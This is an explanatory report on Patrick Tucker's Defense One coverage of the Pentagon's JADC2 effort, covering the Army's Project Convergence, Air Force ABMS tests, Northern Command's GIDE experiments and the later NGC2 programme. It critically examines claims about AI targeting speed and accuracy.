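# Patrick Tucker's reporting on JADC2 and AI in battlefield command and control

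## What is JADC2, and how did Patrick Tucker come to report on it?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Defense Department's concept for linking the sensors and weapons of all the armed services in one network. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Each service had built its own tactical network, and Hoehn (2022) explained in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, that Army networks could not connect with those of the Navy or the Air Force. JADC2 was meant to connect these networks and add software that identifies targets in the pooled data and recommends a weapon for each. The Pentagon began the work in 2019, according to MeriTalk, but the service chiefs were already presenting the idea in speeches two years earlier.

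Patrick Tucker is science and technology editor of Defense One, a US trade publication on defence. According to his author page at Nextgov, which also runs his articles, he was deputy editor of the magazine *The Futurist* for nine years and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about a world in which data is used to predict what people will do. In 2017 he was reporting what admirals and generals told professional audiences about networked warfare. In September 2020 the Army flew him and other reporters to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona to see Project Convergence, its series of experiments for JADC2.

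### Command and control, and the case for speed

Command and control (C2) means the authority, people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct forces. Hoehn separated two issues that Congress has usually considered under that term: who has the authority to command, and how technology brings commanders information and carries back their orders. JADC2 is mainly about the technology, but it also affects authority. Commanders have traditionally held their powers within one domain, so if a network lets the Army fire a missile at a threat at sea, there is a question of who makes that decision.

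Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find a target, identify it, decide whether to attack, assign a weapon, strike, and check the result. "Sensor to shooter" refers to the part of the chain from detecting the target to firing at it, and also to the time that part takes. Moving information between systems that do not connect takes up some of that time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" in testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

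Officials usually explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from the Air Force fighter pilot John Boyd. A fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then repeats the cycle. Whoever completes it faster forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used a simpler example in remarks that Defense One included in a March 2021 podcast on JADC2. He said Napoleon had a four-hour start on the British because he issued his orders at about two in the morning and they got up at dawn. Milley added that the quality of the decision matters as well as its speed.

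Faster strikes can greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search for a moving target. In a hypothetical example, not drawn from any test, a missile launcher fires and drives off at 40 km/h. The attacker loses sight of it, and it can go in any direction. If the answering strike takes 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher can be up to 10 km away, and the search area is about 314 square kilometres. If the strike takes one minute, the launcher has gone less than 0.7 km, and the area is about 1.4 square kilometres. Cutting the time by a factor of 15 shrinks the search area by a factor of more than 200. The same cut helps much less against a bridge, or against a launcher that a drone keeps in view throughout.

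The time JADC2 would save depended on what it was compared with. Hoehn reported that officials contrasted decisions made within hours, minutes or even seconds with a "multiday process", and gave the example of air operations, which commanders plan 72 to 96 hours ahead. Tucker's colleague Ben Watson, a former soldier, doubted the contrast. He had worked in an operations centre in Afghanistan, where everything moved quickly when troops were under fire. Tucker answered that the officials he had heard described a drop from several minutes to perhaps one or two, with hours saved on some kinds of target. That is a much smaller saving than days to seconds, and probably closer to what a soldier under fire would notice.

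The bigger claim has lasted, though. In his testimony, Stanley credited the Pentagon's AI and data software with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in the 2026 war with Iran. He also said that synchronising targeting in the Middle East had gone from taking weeks to taking hours. He did not say when the timing starts or ends for either figure, so neither can be compared with the minutes Tucker reported.

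### Three programmes and an analogy with Uber

JADC2 was to be built from separate service programs rather than ordered as a single system. The Army had Project Convergence, the Navy had Project Overmatch, and the Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which GAO, the audit office of Congress, described in 2023 as a secure communications network for sharing data from the field faster. The services soon argued over whose data standard the others would have to adopt.

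The Pentagon's favourite comparison for the finished system was Uber. Hoehn explained that Uber's algorithm uses the positions of riders and drivers to find the best match by distance, travel time and number of passengers. JADC2 would similarly match a target with the weapon best placed to attack it, whether a missile or something non-explosive such as a cyberattack. Getting the data would be harder than the matching, because targets don't volunteer their positions as Uber's riders do, and an enemy may jam the military's communications.

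JADC2 also had no price. Hoehn pointed out to Congress that the department had no official programme or budget request for it. When Watson asked Tucker what it would cost, Tucker said the short answer was "all of it" and described JADC2 as a ten-year vision that was drawing in older programmes.

### The "giant, armed nervous system" of 2017

Tucker first wrote at length about the idea in September 2017, before it was called JADC2, in the Defense One article *The Future the US Military is Constructing: a Giant, Armed Nervous System*. He claimed that the leaders of the Air Force, Navy, Army and Marines were converging on one plan to connect every jet, destroyer, tank and pocket device, so that each would share data and track the state of all the others. He compared this network to the nervous system of an octopus or squid, but at enormous scale and with weapons.

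General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, had explained it by comparing aircraft to Teslas. He told an Air Force Association audience that month that every Tesla is connected to every other Tesla. When one hits a pothole, he said, the self-driving cars behind it steer around the hole, and a car with a human driver adjusts its shock absorbers. Goldfein wanted aircraft to share information in the same way, so that a plane that ran into electronic jamming would immediately alert the others, and they would automatically avoid the jamming. He asked his audience to think of aircraft as nodes in a network instead of as individual planes.

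The comparison leaves out a difficulty that Tucker described in the 2021 podcast. Tesla builds all of its cars and controls their software, whereas American weapons come from competing companies with proprietary data and designs, and the services bought them to operate independently. He said it was hard to get even an F-22 fighter and an F-35 to exchange data, though both come from the same vendor, because a common data standard meant breaking into silos that had taken a long time to build. He thought Russia and China had an advantage because they could order their suppliers to make everything compatible from the start. Senior officers had told him that the American advantage was long experience of training as a joint force and with allies.

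Admiral John Richardson, the chief of naval operations, had been blunter than Goldfein. "I want to network everything to everything," he said at a Navy technology conference in July 2017. He based his argument on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Cheap satellites and ubiquitous cameras were eroding the United States' long-held lead in observing, he said, so the competition was shifting to what each side did with the flood of data. He argued that linking platforms would win that competition, with progress that would be "not exponential" but "factorial". He was using the mathematical terms loosely. The number of possible links among *n* platforms is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of *n*, and there is no guarantee that each new link is useful.

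Tucker distinguished the service chiefs' plan from the "network-centric warfare" of more than a decade before by its scale and aim. He described the older concept as a way to bring multiple networks into operations more efficiently, while the chiefs now wanted to connect everything, including networks within networks, into a single web.

The systems that existed in 2017 were much more limited than that. An F-35B had passed targeting data over an experimental link to a destroyer, which shot down a target drone with an SM-6 missile. The Marines had staged a beach assault in which robots, ships, satellites and amphibious vehicles shared information about targets, and were looking at tank armour that would report the direction of an attack. The Air Force had a handheld device that showed troops a common picture of the battlefield on Google Maps, and was setting up connection tests in Nevada.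 As evidence that the services' leaders were converging on the idea, Tucker had two service chiefs speaking on the record. For the Army, he had a research programme and unnamed people close to the drafting of a concept paper. This was limited evidence for a claim about all four services, but the claim held up. Within a few years the Army, Navy and Air Force each had a named programme under the JADC2 heading.

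Tucker ended by writing that the effort to understand how well all the parts would work together had "only barely begun". The push was still too new to have drawn much concern from the public or Congress, he wrote, but he added, "But that will change." He did note one arms-control specialist's unease on Twitter, and followed it with a passage on Skynet and the human veto. He was right about Congress, at least. By January 2022, Hoehn was giving its members a list of open issues, from missing cost estimates to the role AI should play in command decisions.

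### A missed missile battery in the South Pacific

In the March 2021 podcast, Watson pressed Tucker on what JADC2 would change in an actual fight, and Tucker gave a hypothetical example. American forces have to take a stretch of land in the South Pacific defended by anti-aircraft missile batteries. Reconnaissance aircraft look for the batteries but miss one. By the time anyone spots it, aircraft and perhaps amphibious vehicles are on their way, and infantry may already be ashore.

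In the old way of fighting, the staff would like to send an F-22, which is hard to detect on radar, but it is in use elsewhere. They send an F-15, which radar detects easily, and the battery shoots it down. The operations centre then discusses whether to attack the battery with an amphibious unit, the long-range cannon on another island, or the infantry. A smart commander will decide using tactics learned long ago. Meanwhile, the enemy may be trucking another battery to a new position, which would make it even harder for the next F-15 to get in.

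With JADC2, a drone or satellite spots the battery, and software works out which weapon is in range and best suited, perhaps an F-15 or a closer infantry unit. If something happens to that unit, the job passes to the next weapon without a meeting, because, in Tucker's words, "all of that happens automatically". The battery's crew gains little by shooting down the F-15 when three other attackers can follow almost at once. The system therefore promises a faster first shot and an attack that continues after one attacker is lost. Tucker was describing how JADC2 was "supposed to work", and he did not say at what point, if any, a person would approve each new assignment.

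To reassign weapons, the software needs current and accurate data on where every friendly weapon nearby is, whether it is free, what it can reach, and what is likely to happen to it on the way. The services have to report all this in a form that one program can read. General James McConville, the Army chief of staff, said in the same podcast that until you deal with the data problem "you really don't have a system". Reassignment also requires a spare F-15, cannon or infantry unit. If all of them are busy, faster matching only means that the commander finds out sooner.

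Tucker said the concept assumed strong connections between units close to the enemy, through mesh networks, in which each device passes messages on for its neighbours. He thought securing a link between two nearby objects was manageable, but securing a satellite link back to Washington was harder. But the planners also expected heavy jamming, and expected stealth aircraft and some drones to stay nearly silent in the opening phase. The result, he said, was a form of networked warfare in which many of the participants barely communicate. Part of the answer was to let drones operate on their own for long stretches and to use AI to find gaps in the jamming, which General Paul Selva, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had likened to the holes in Swiss cheese. This fits poorly with the South Pacific story, because a silent drone cannot report a battery to the network, and a weapon that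 has lost its link cannot take over the job.

Watson responded that the story "assumes a lot of the enemy". The enemy in it moves trucks and fires missiles but uses no decoys, feeds no false data into the network and doesn't attack the relays. McConville conceded part of this. He said the Army should expect adversaries to target the technology, and that it now spoke of "kill webs", which have several routes from sensor to weapon, instead of chains that fail when one link breaks. Tucker's example fairly describes what the Pentagon was promising, but as a forecast of battle it leaves out most of what a capable opponent would try.

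### Name and management in 2026

The concept is now called CJADC2, with the first C standing for "combined", the military word for operations with allies. Tucker credited the Army with the extra letter, since it works closely with allied armies such as Poland's. The Pentagon as a whole had adopted it by August 2023, when *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) quoted the deputy head of the department's AI office calling it a signal to allies and partners. In February 2024 the department declared a "minimum viable" version ready, according to *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024). But a GAO audit, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), still called CJADC2 a concept and found that, six years in, the services were working largely in isolation and without clear goals.

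It is harder to say who runs it. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) described a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed on 9 March 2026, ordering the department to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. Maven is Palantir software that gathers intelligence and operational data on one display. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Feinberg also told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to write a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and assess whether the whole effort needs a single manager. Two months later Stanley told Congress that the department "will evaluate" centralising it. In August a Pentagon official would not say directly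 how far the commands had integrated CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

As far as the department has disclosed, responsibility is still divided. The services keep their own projects; in July 2026, *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (Host, 2026) still described Overmatch as the Navy's contribution to CJADC2. Maven belongs to Stanley's office, which was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026, when the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the department's announcement, reprinted as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*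 (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokespeople declined later that month to confirm who directs the Maven programme. The office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy.

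## What did Tucker see AI do at the Army's Project Convergence?

On 23 September 2020, at Yuma Proving Ground, Tucker watched software pick out targets in images from drones and vehicles and recommend which weapon should fire at them. His Defense One article, *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment*, describes how the Army simulated a land invasion that day with 34 technologies just out of the laboratory. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that the invasion was set in 2035 and that existing helicopters and vehicles stood in for models the Army did not have yet.

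The Army had carefully chosen what to show its visitors. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, which ran the modernisation effort, said his people had started six weeks earlier with many more technologies and dropped the ones that would not be ready. The main exercise had already ended on 18 September, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, and leaders decided to run a further test the following week. Tucker therefore saw equipment after five weeks of practice.

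### Three phases of an invasion

The first phase, "Penetrate", began when satellites in low orbit detected anti-aircraft missile launchers. Their data went to the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station that processes satellite data, at a base in Washington state more than a thousand miles from Yuma. A TITAN operator sent a target message to Yuma, and from there a fire command went to the Extended Range Cannon Artillery (ERCA), a new gun with a range of 70 km. Tucker mentioned no AI in this step and did not report whether the gun hit anything.

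Dead Center, an object-detection program running on a drone, then helped a scout helicopter find the armoured personnel carrier that served as the enemy's air-defence command post. A smaller drone launched from the helicopter extended the mesh network beyond 50 km. A Gray Eagle, a large armed drone, flew itself in at 300 feet instead of its usual 10,000 or so and hit the vehicle with a Hellfire missile.

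In "Disintegrate", the second phase, helicopters and a drone looked for the remaining air defences and sent their sensor data through the mesh network to FIRESTORM. This program mapped the battlefield and recommended a weapon for each target. ERCA hit a rocket launcher about 56 km away. One Gray Eagle also passed a target's position to another, using only its camera, without GPS or a laser. The second drone was supposed to drop a glide bomb, but the communication link failed briefly, nobody could tell whether the bomb had been released, and the target survived.

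In the last phase, "Exploit", crewed and uncrewed ground vehicles moved in. Their operators found armoured trucks using aided target recognition, software that picks out likely targets in sensor images, and FIRESTORM assigned combat vehicles to attack them. A small drone with the same software found infantry fighting vehicles, and FIRESTORM responded with mortar fire to pin them down until something could hit them directly.

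The target recognition program identified what was in an image. Given a target, FIRESTORM worked out who should shoot at it. FIRESTORM had been a laboratory project only a year earlier, according to AFCEA, the military communications association, and it chose weapons whose fire would not endanger friendly aircraft. In a Defense One podcast a year later, Tucker said the software took into account each unit's location, its condition and whether it was armed. When Watson compared it with Clippy, Microsoft Office's former paperclip assistant, Tucker agreed: "It's kind of Clippy for the future of war." In his article, he wrote in one place that FIRESTORM made recommendations and in another that it "issued orders", which leaves the human operator's role unclear.

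### The misses

Several attacks failed. Tucker wrote that the video sometimes showed the target still standing after the shot. In *Lessons learned*, an eyewitness report for the defence publisher Janes, Roque described "multiple misfires" and rising tension at the base as people asked whether the network was the single point of failure. The performance of the big gun, the ERCA, is also uncertain. Tucker credited it with the 56 km hit in his article, but in the podcast he said, "The ERCA missed". Both can be true, since the gun had targets in two phases and he reported the result of only one. He gave no count of shots and hits, and except for the glide bomb he did not say whether the software, the network or the weapon was at fault.

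Brigadier General Ross Coffman, one of the main organisers, acknowledged that target recognition was the weakest part. "Aided target recognition, it's brittle," he told reporters. Brittle software works in conditions like those it was trained on and fails when they change. Coffman wanted more training data and software that worked from a vehicle moving over rough ground. He was much happier with the mapping and with how aircraft had coordinated with each other and with ground forces.

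Murray acknowledged that "we missed a couple of targets" but said it "really doesn't matter", because the ability to see, decide and act first had worked. That is fair if the experiment was about moving data from a sensor to a gun, but it is a poor answer to Coffman's problem. Gunners can correct a shell that lands wide, but if the software has mistaken one kind of vehicle for another, a faster network means they fire at the wrong vehicle sooner.

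The Army planned to fix this by putting programmers near the front. Lieutenant General Charles Flynn, the Army's deputy chief of staff, said that changing an algorithm meant calling someone in Atlanta and asking for it in 12 hours, and that the enemy would not wait. About 25 people were to start training in January 2021 to write software and analyse data close to combat. Murray said 15,000 soldiers had shown interest in the second course, which had 30 places. In 2021 soldiers in the field rewrote recognition algorithms between runs when the software misclassified a target. Flynn's plan left open how anyone would test such a change before relying on it in battle.

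Tucker's own conclusion was favourable. He argued that missing is different from failing, and that failure in an experiment, unlike failure in a war, is a natural part of discovery. He thought the Army had taken a risk by letting reporters watch robots miss, whereas the Air Force told them about its demonstrations afterwards. He also recalled that researchers in 1966 had expected to solve computer vision in a summer, and sided with the roboticists who expect progress to be slow and full of setbacks. His argument depends on the Army finding out why things went wrong and fixing them, and the Army's work over the following year gives the argument some support.

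### Fifteen minutes to under one

Tucker's article ends with the claim that the Army had shown it could sense a target, pass the data through AI and hit the target in less than one minute instead of 15. He did not say who timed this, or on which shots. The claim can hardly be true of the longest shot. At an assumed constant speed of 1,000 metres per second, a shell needs 56 seconds to cover 56 km, which leaves less than four seconds to detect the launcher, send the data, choose a weapon and aim it. A real shell would take longer because it slows down and flies in an arc. Probably the timing stopped when the gun received its order, or the figure came from much shorter shots.

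Roque's report supports the first explanation. It describes the goal as cutting "the decision-making cycle" from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which the Army "seemingly achieved". The proving ground's own account, the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army*, described the interval as the time from identifying a target to "prosecution", a military term for attacking it. That could mean either the order to attack or the impact.

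Lieutenant General James Richardson, by then acting head of Army Futures Command, later gave a third version. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of a briefing at the Washington think tank, he said that soldiers at the National Training Center take about 14 minutes on average from seeing a target to putting rounds on it. After the 2021 experiment, he said, "we got that down to seconds". His measure does include the shell's flight time, so "seconds" makes sense only at short range, unless he was using the definition loosely. The comparison is also uneven, because the 14 minutes is an average from training against an opposing force that is trying to win, while the seconds come from an experiment the Army had spent months preparing. Some of the improvement may be due to that preparation.

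The software still plausibly saved minutes. Much of the old delay came from people talking to each other and working out where everyone was, and a program that already has the positions can skip that. But the Army published a figure only for speed, not for accuracy. If each attack takes one minute and half of them miss at random, a hit takes two minutes on average. That is still far better than 15, provided that someone notices each miss and the gun has enough shells.

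In 2021 the Army found that the services had no common message format for reporting that a target was already destroyed. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed that year's experiment, warned at the briefing that an algorithm could use up a unit's ammunition on a destroyed target. His team proposed a new format.

### The larger experiment of 2021

The first lesson from 2020 was that many of the technologies could not exchange data with each other. Tucker reported on the response in October 2021, in Defense One's *The Biggest Lesson from the Army’s Connect-Everything Experiment*. For three weeks that August, testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland had run data from the 2020 experiment through a "joint systems integration laboratory". The laboratory checked whether each device connected with everything else on the network, rather than only whether it worked by itself, as ordinary weapons testing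 does. Engineers could then find mismatched formats before the exercise in the desert. Richardson said he did not know what the Army would have done without the laboratory, because there were only two weeks to prepare on site. The laboratory's work is the best evidence for Tucker's view that the failures were useful.

The 2021 experiment was much bigger. About 1,500 people from every service except the Coast Guard took part over six weeks, according to the Army's own account, *Army assesses wins, challenges as PC21 experimentation comes to a close* (Thompson, 2021). The experiment involved 110 technologies, three times as many as the year before, in scenarios that simulated a war with China across long distances, according to Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment*.

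The clearest advance in AI was in scouting. Four ground robots and two tethered drones searched an area with almost no human control. Colonel Andre Abadie, who led the planning, said soldiers gave the robots an area, and the machines coordinated how to search it and report threats. But the robots weren't yet ready to scout against an enemy, because they needed GPS, which can be jammed, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light that an enemy can detect. "It lights me up like a Christmas tree," Abadie said of lidar. "I'll die soon."

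The network had a similar limit. The Army gave each of its seven scenarios five days and tested the network under electronic attack on only one of them, which is lenient for a system meant to fight China. Richardson said the network was also degraded on some other days because "we did it to ourselves". One cause was that every device kept broadcasting its position, which used 96 per cent of the bandwidth on some days. Engineers could make the mesh network harder to jam, but they might lose range or capacity.

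A common operating picture, one shared display of friendly and enemy forces, was harder to get working than the robots. Murray said a commander who wanted a joint picture would probably be looking at four different screens. Magsig's team had planned the shared picture as a warm-up, but it took three weeks. Symbols arrived upside down, and a box that was green on the Navy's display turned red on the Army's. He estimated that they ended up about 95 per cent integrated, but a colour error that makes a friendly force look like an enemy would be a serious fault in the remaining 5 per cent.

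The Army's press account mentioned room for improvement but focused on "promising results" and named budgets as the main constraint. Army officers were more critical when they wrote for their peers. In *Project Convergence*, Richardson (2022), an Army general, called the 2020 experiment "rudimentary" and said it did not reflect how the US military fights now. None of the five data fabrics (software that lets programs find and read each other's data) tested in 2021 was mature enough. The gateways that carried information between the services' networks helped, but became single points of failure. Tucker's reports from 2020 and 2021 were, if anything, less critical of the Army than Richardson was.

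### From experiment to Next Generation Command and Control

Reporters relied more on officials' accounts of the next round. Defense One's *The Military’s Network Warfare Experiment Scaled Up This Year* (2022) described an experiment stretching from California to Hawaii and Australia, an unmanned Black Hawk helicopter carrying more than 3,000 pounds of cargo, and attacks with "many, many missiles" instead of one. A program called Synchronized High Optempo Targeting (SHOT) applied commanders' priorities to sensor data and picked the best targets. The article quotes officials who called the first scenario a success, but it doesn't describe any missed shots like those that made the 2020 report so informative.

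The Army then moved from yearly experiments to a product, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with applications that all draw on the same data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: radios and satellite links, computers, shared data, and applications. Soldiers tried an early version at Project Convergence in March 2025 (Heininger, 2025, *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*). That July the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin built a second one for the 25th.

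The first security review was alarming. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, quoted an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Anduril answered that the memo was an outdated snapshot, Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army's chief information officer said the review had helped to sort and reduce the risks. These answers are compatible with the memo, which described an early prototype. But controlling who can see the data is a basic requirement for a system meant to put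 it all in one place.

By the following summer, the Army was continuously checking new software, officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Monitoring tools had detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it.

The earlier claim about timing came up again in the field tests. The Washington Times (2025) reported on the 4th Infantry Division's test at Fort Carson, Colorado, that December, where the division met 11 of its 13 main objectives. The artillery software could not calculate some of the fire missions, and the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that part had not been due until January. A decision to strike had previously taken up to 20 minutes, while staff made sure that the airspace was clear, soldiers on the ground were safe and the weapon was ready. "We've gone from minutes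 to, right now, seconds," said Major Walt Ange, who ran the cell responsible for this. He was timing the decision, not the shell's flight, and the 2020 figure probably measured the same thing. The starting point was still up to 20 minutes, so five years after Yuma, the saving that Tucker saw had not reached this division's ordinary practice.

The biggest test came in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers of the division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6. Ellis said the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions was what really worked, and that it let his troops fire and move faster, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). A shared picture had taken three weeks to patch together in 2021, although that effort involved joining the displays of several services rather than those of one division.

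DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, reported that soldiers also valued the location tracking and some of the AI applications. But hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Troops cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reported that some kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. The soldiers were firing blanks, so the exercise could not show whether faster decisions led to more hits. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) called the system "ready to scale" and said it shortened the kill chain, but did not say how long it took.

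That June, Tucker's Defense One colleague Lauren Williams reported in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) that Anduril would lead the work of bringing the two divisions' versions of the system together. In October the company received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue developing the data layer, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026). I Corps, which oversees troops across the Indo-Pacific, is next to receive the system. Its commander said that finishing there by the end of fiscal 2027 depended on money he did not control.

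GAO found in August that the Army wanted to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal 2032, but had no schedule of which units would get it each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The full set for the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion. Early in 2026, the Army's test command had judged the radios and satellite links "resilient and effective," but noted that the tests had not pushed them to full capacity. It left simulated jamming and lost connections as a focus for later tests.

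## What did the Air Force and Northern Command claim, and how far did it hold up?

The Air Force began demonstrating ABMS, its part of JADC2, nine months before the Army's first Project Convergence. It called the demonstrations on-ramps. At the first, in December 2019, engineers linked SpaceX's Starlink satellites to a gunship and tested a way for F-22 and F-35 fighters to exchange data without revealing themselves. The second, in September 2020, was a mock defence of the United States against cruise missiles. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, planned the scenario.

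### Six drones over New Mexico

In the scenario, an enemy attacked American computer networks and then satellites before launching six cruise missiles. Target drones over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico stood in for the missiles. According to Defense One's *The Air Force’s ‘Connect Everything’ Project Just Had a Big Success* (2020), sensors sent their data to CloudONE, an Air Force cloud that ran on Amazon and Microsoft services. AI software analysed the data, and commanders saw the result on a common operating picture, first in a conference room at Joint Base Andrews outside Washington and then on tablets in a hangar. The tablets showed classified and unclassified information together. An Army howitzer then shot down one of the drones with a hypervelocity projectile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound.

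In Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2*, a Northern Command officer described the procedure this would replace. One person watches one radar, another watches the positions of friendly forces, and they play "a 12-minute-long telephone game". The data comes together only in the head of the colonel who has to decide. A cruise missile flying at an assumed 900 km/h covers 180 km in those 12 minutes.

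Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said the kill chain took "seconds, not minutes or hours". A projectile at Mach 5 covers 10 km in about six seconds, so the figure is physically possible here, as it was not for the Army's 56 km artillery shot. But Roper didn't say when the timing started, and he was judging his own programme. He had also started the work on the projectile in 2013, when he ran another Pentagon office, and told reporters it was "near and dear to my heart".

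The Air Force disclosed who took part and which weapons they fired, and it confirmed the howitzer's kill. The main result for a missile defence is whether it stopped every missile, but Roper declined to say whether the defenders had stopped all six, according to Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force’s second test* (2020).

The AI did better at identifying the missiles than at advising what to do about them. Anduril's Lattice program combined readings from different sensors into one object, classified it and alerted a person. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said the software's confidence rose with repeated observations of the threat. "I'm not a skeptic after watching today," he told reporters. But Roper said the tools that generated courses of action for commanders needed more work and that he "would not give it the check box". Anduril's head of strategy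 said the company was still building the function that would recommend a weapon for each target.

Links between the test ranges also dropped out all day, partly because of the weather. In the days before the test, some feeds reached Andrews five minutes late because they had to pass through the Pentagon's network for secret information, which is designed for security rather than speed. With that delay, a missile flying at 900 km/h would appear 75 km behind its true position. But programmers sitting beside the operators could fix some faults in about a minute.

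### What reporters saw

In Defense One's March 2021 podcast *JADC2, explained*, Tucker said that bringing people out to watch on-ramps was "not a thing that the Air Force ever did". This was wrong, or at least too sweeping, because Defense News and several other outlets had visited the control centre at Andrews, and Breaking Defense had inspected one of the robot guard dogs.

Their visit was on 2 September, though, the day before the test. They saw the screens and met the planners, and Roper and VanHerck briefed a small group on the evening of the test. But they had nothing like the video of missed targets at Yuma to check what happened in New Mexico. Tucker was more accurate in Defense One's *Project Convergence and the Louisiana Maneuvers* (2021), where he said the Air Force "will tell you afterwards" how an on-ramp went.

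Roper volunteered the dropped links and the immature planning tools to reporters at Andrews, and said an on-ramp should have "a healthy combination of successes and failures". The Defense One report mentioned none of these problems. It relied on official statements, an email from a spokesperson and remarks at an industry event, and gave the date of the preview as the date of the experiment. Its account was rosier than those of the outlets that had gone to Andrews, so some of the missing candour was due to how Defense One covered the test.

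### Days of warning from a car park

Northern Command's own tests, the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), dealt with the earlier problem of noticing an enemy's preparations. Tucker reported on the July 2021 test in Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*. The test involved all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, in a scenario where a rival such as China or Russia threatened a supply route like the Panama Canal.

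VanHerck said the test used no new sensors. He wanted to put existing data in a cloud where software could analyse it. Major General Angela Cadwell of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command that VanHerck also led, had given an example of data going unused in the March podcast. She said radars were detecting small drones, but the older systems behind them could not process the readings because they were tuned to threats from the 1980s.

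VanHerck gave the example of a car park near a rival's base. The software counts the cars over time and calculates the average. When the count differs from the average by more than a set amount, the software triggers an alert, and staff direct another sensor, such as a satellite, to look more closely. VanHerck said this "gives us days of advanced warning". He explained that in the past an analyst might not have looked at the satellite image, whereas now the check took minutes.

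The days gained therefore seem to be mostly time an image would have spent waiting for someone to look at it. That is useful, but it provides warning only if the extra cars really mean that an attack is coming. Suppose the software watches 1,000 car parks, and each one crosses the threshold by chance on one day in 100. The staff get ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If only one site in that year shows real preparations for an attack, its alert is easy to overlook. A higher threshold cuts the false alerts but makes the software more likely to miss the real one. VanHerck gave no figure for either kind of error. He also didn't say whether the software had caught a real event, or in how many cases the decision cycle had shrunk "from days to minutes", as Tucker's article put it.

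Tucker attributed these claims to VanHerck, but wrote in his own voice that Northern Command was "farther ahead in some respects" than most of the military. As evidence, he cited its work in the pandemic, when it combined data from retailers and reports from troops equipped with tablets to predict shortages and virus hotspots. He didn't report how accurate the predictions were. VanHerck said the services' experiments were developing new tools, while he was testing whether commands could use the data they had. In practice, the two efforts overlapped. FedScoop's *ABMS test events focus on applying tech to enterprise IT* (2021) shows that the July test ran together with the fifth ABMS event.

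The Pentagon's central AI office later took over GIDE and ran it about every three months with live data. Officials gave GAO some results for its 2025 audit. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours with data tools demonstrated at one event. Another event connected two systems so that planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed operation, instead of comparing slide decks. These claims are more concrete than VanHerck's, and some commands had adopted the planning tool. But the tenfold figure comes from the command itself, and it measures how many targets the staff could handle, not how many they identified correctly.

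### Whose data standard?

The Air Force had started first and expected to set the data standard. Tucker reported that the Army and Navy did not want it to choose for everyone. In the March podcast he said the Army objected because it might deploy a million people, and they would be the ones facing annihilation if the network failed. The Navy had taken much the same position at a press roundtable. Tucker said his account of the Army's view came partly from off-the-record conversations and from the "subtext" of public remarks. His account is therefore good evidence of resentment but weaker evidence of what the Army would have accepted.

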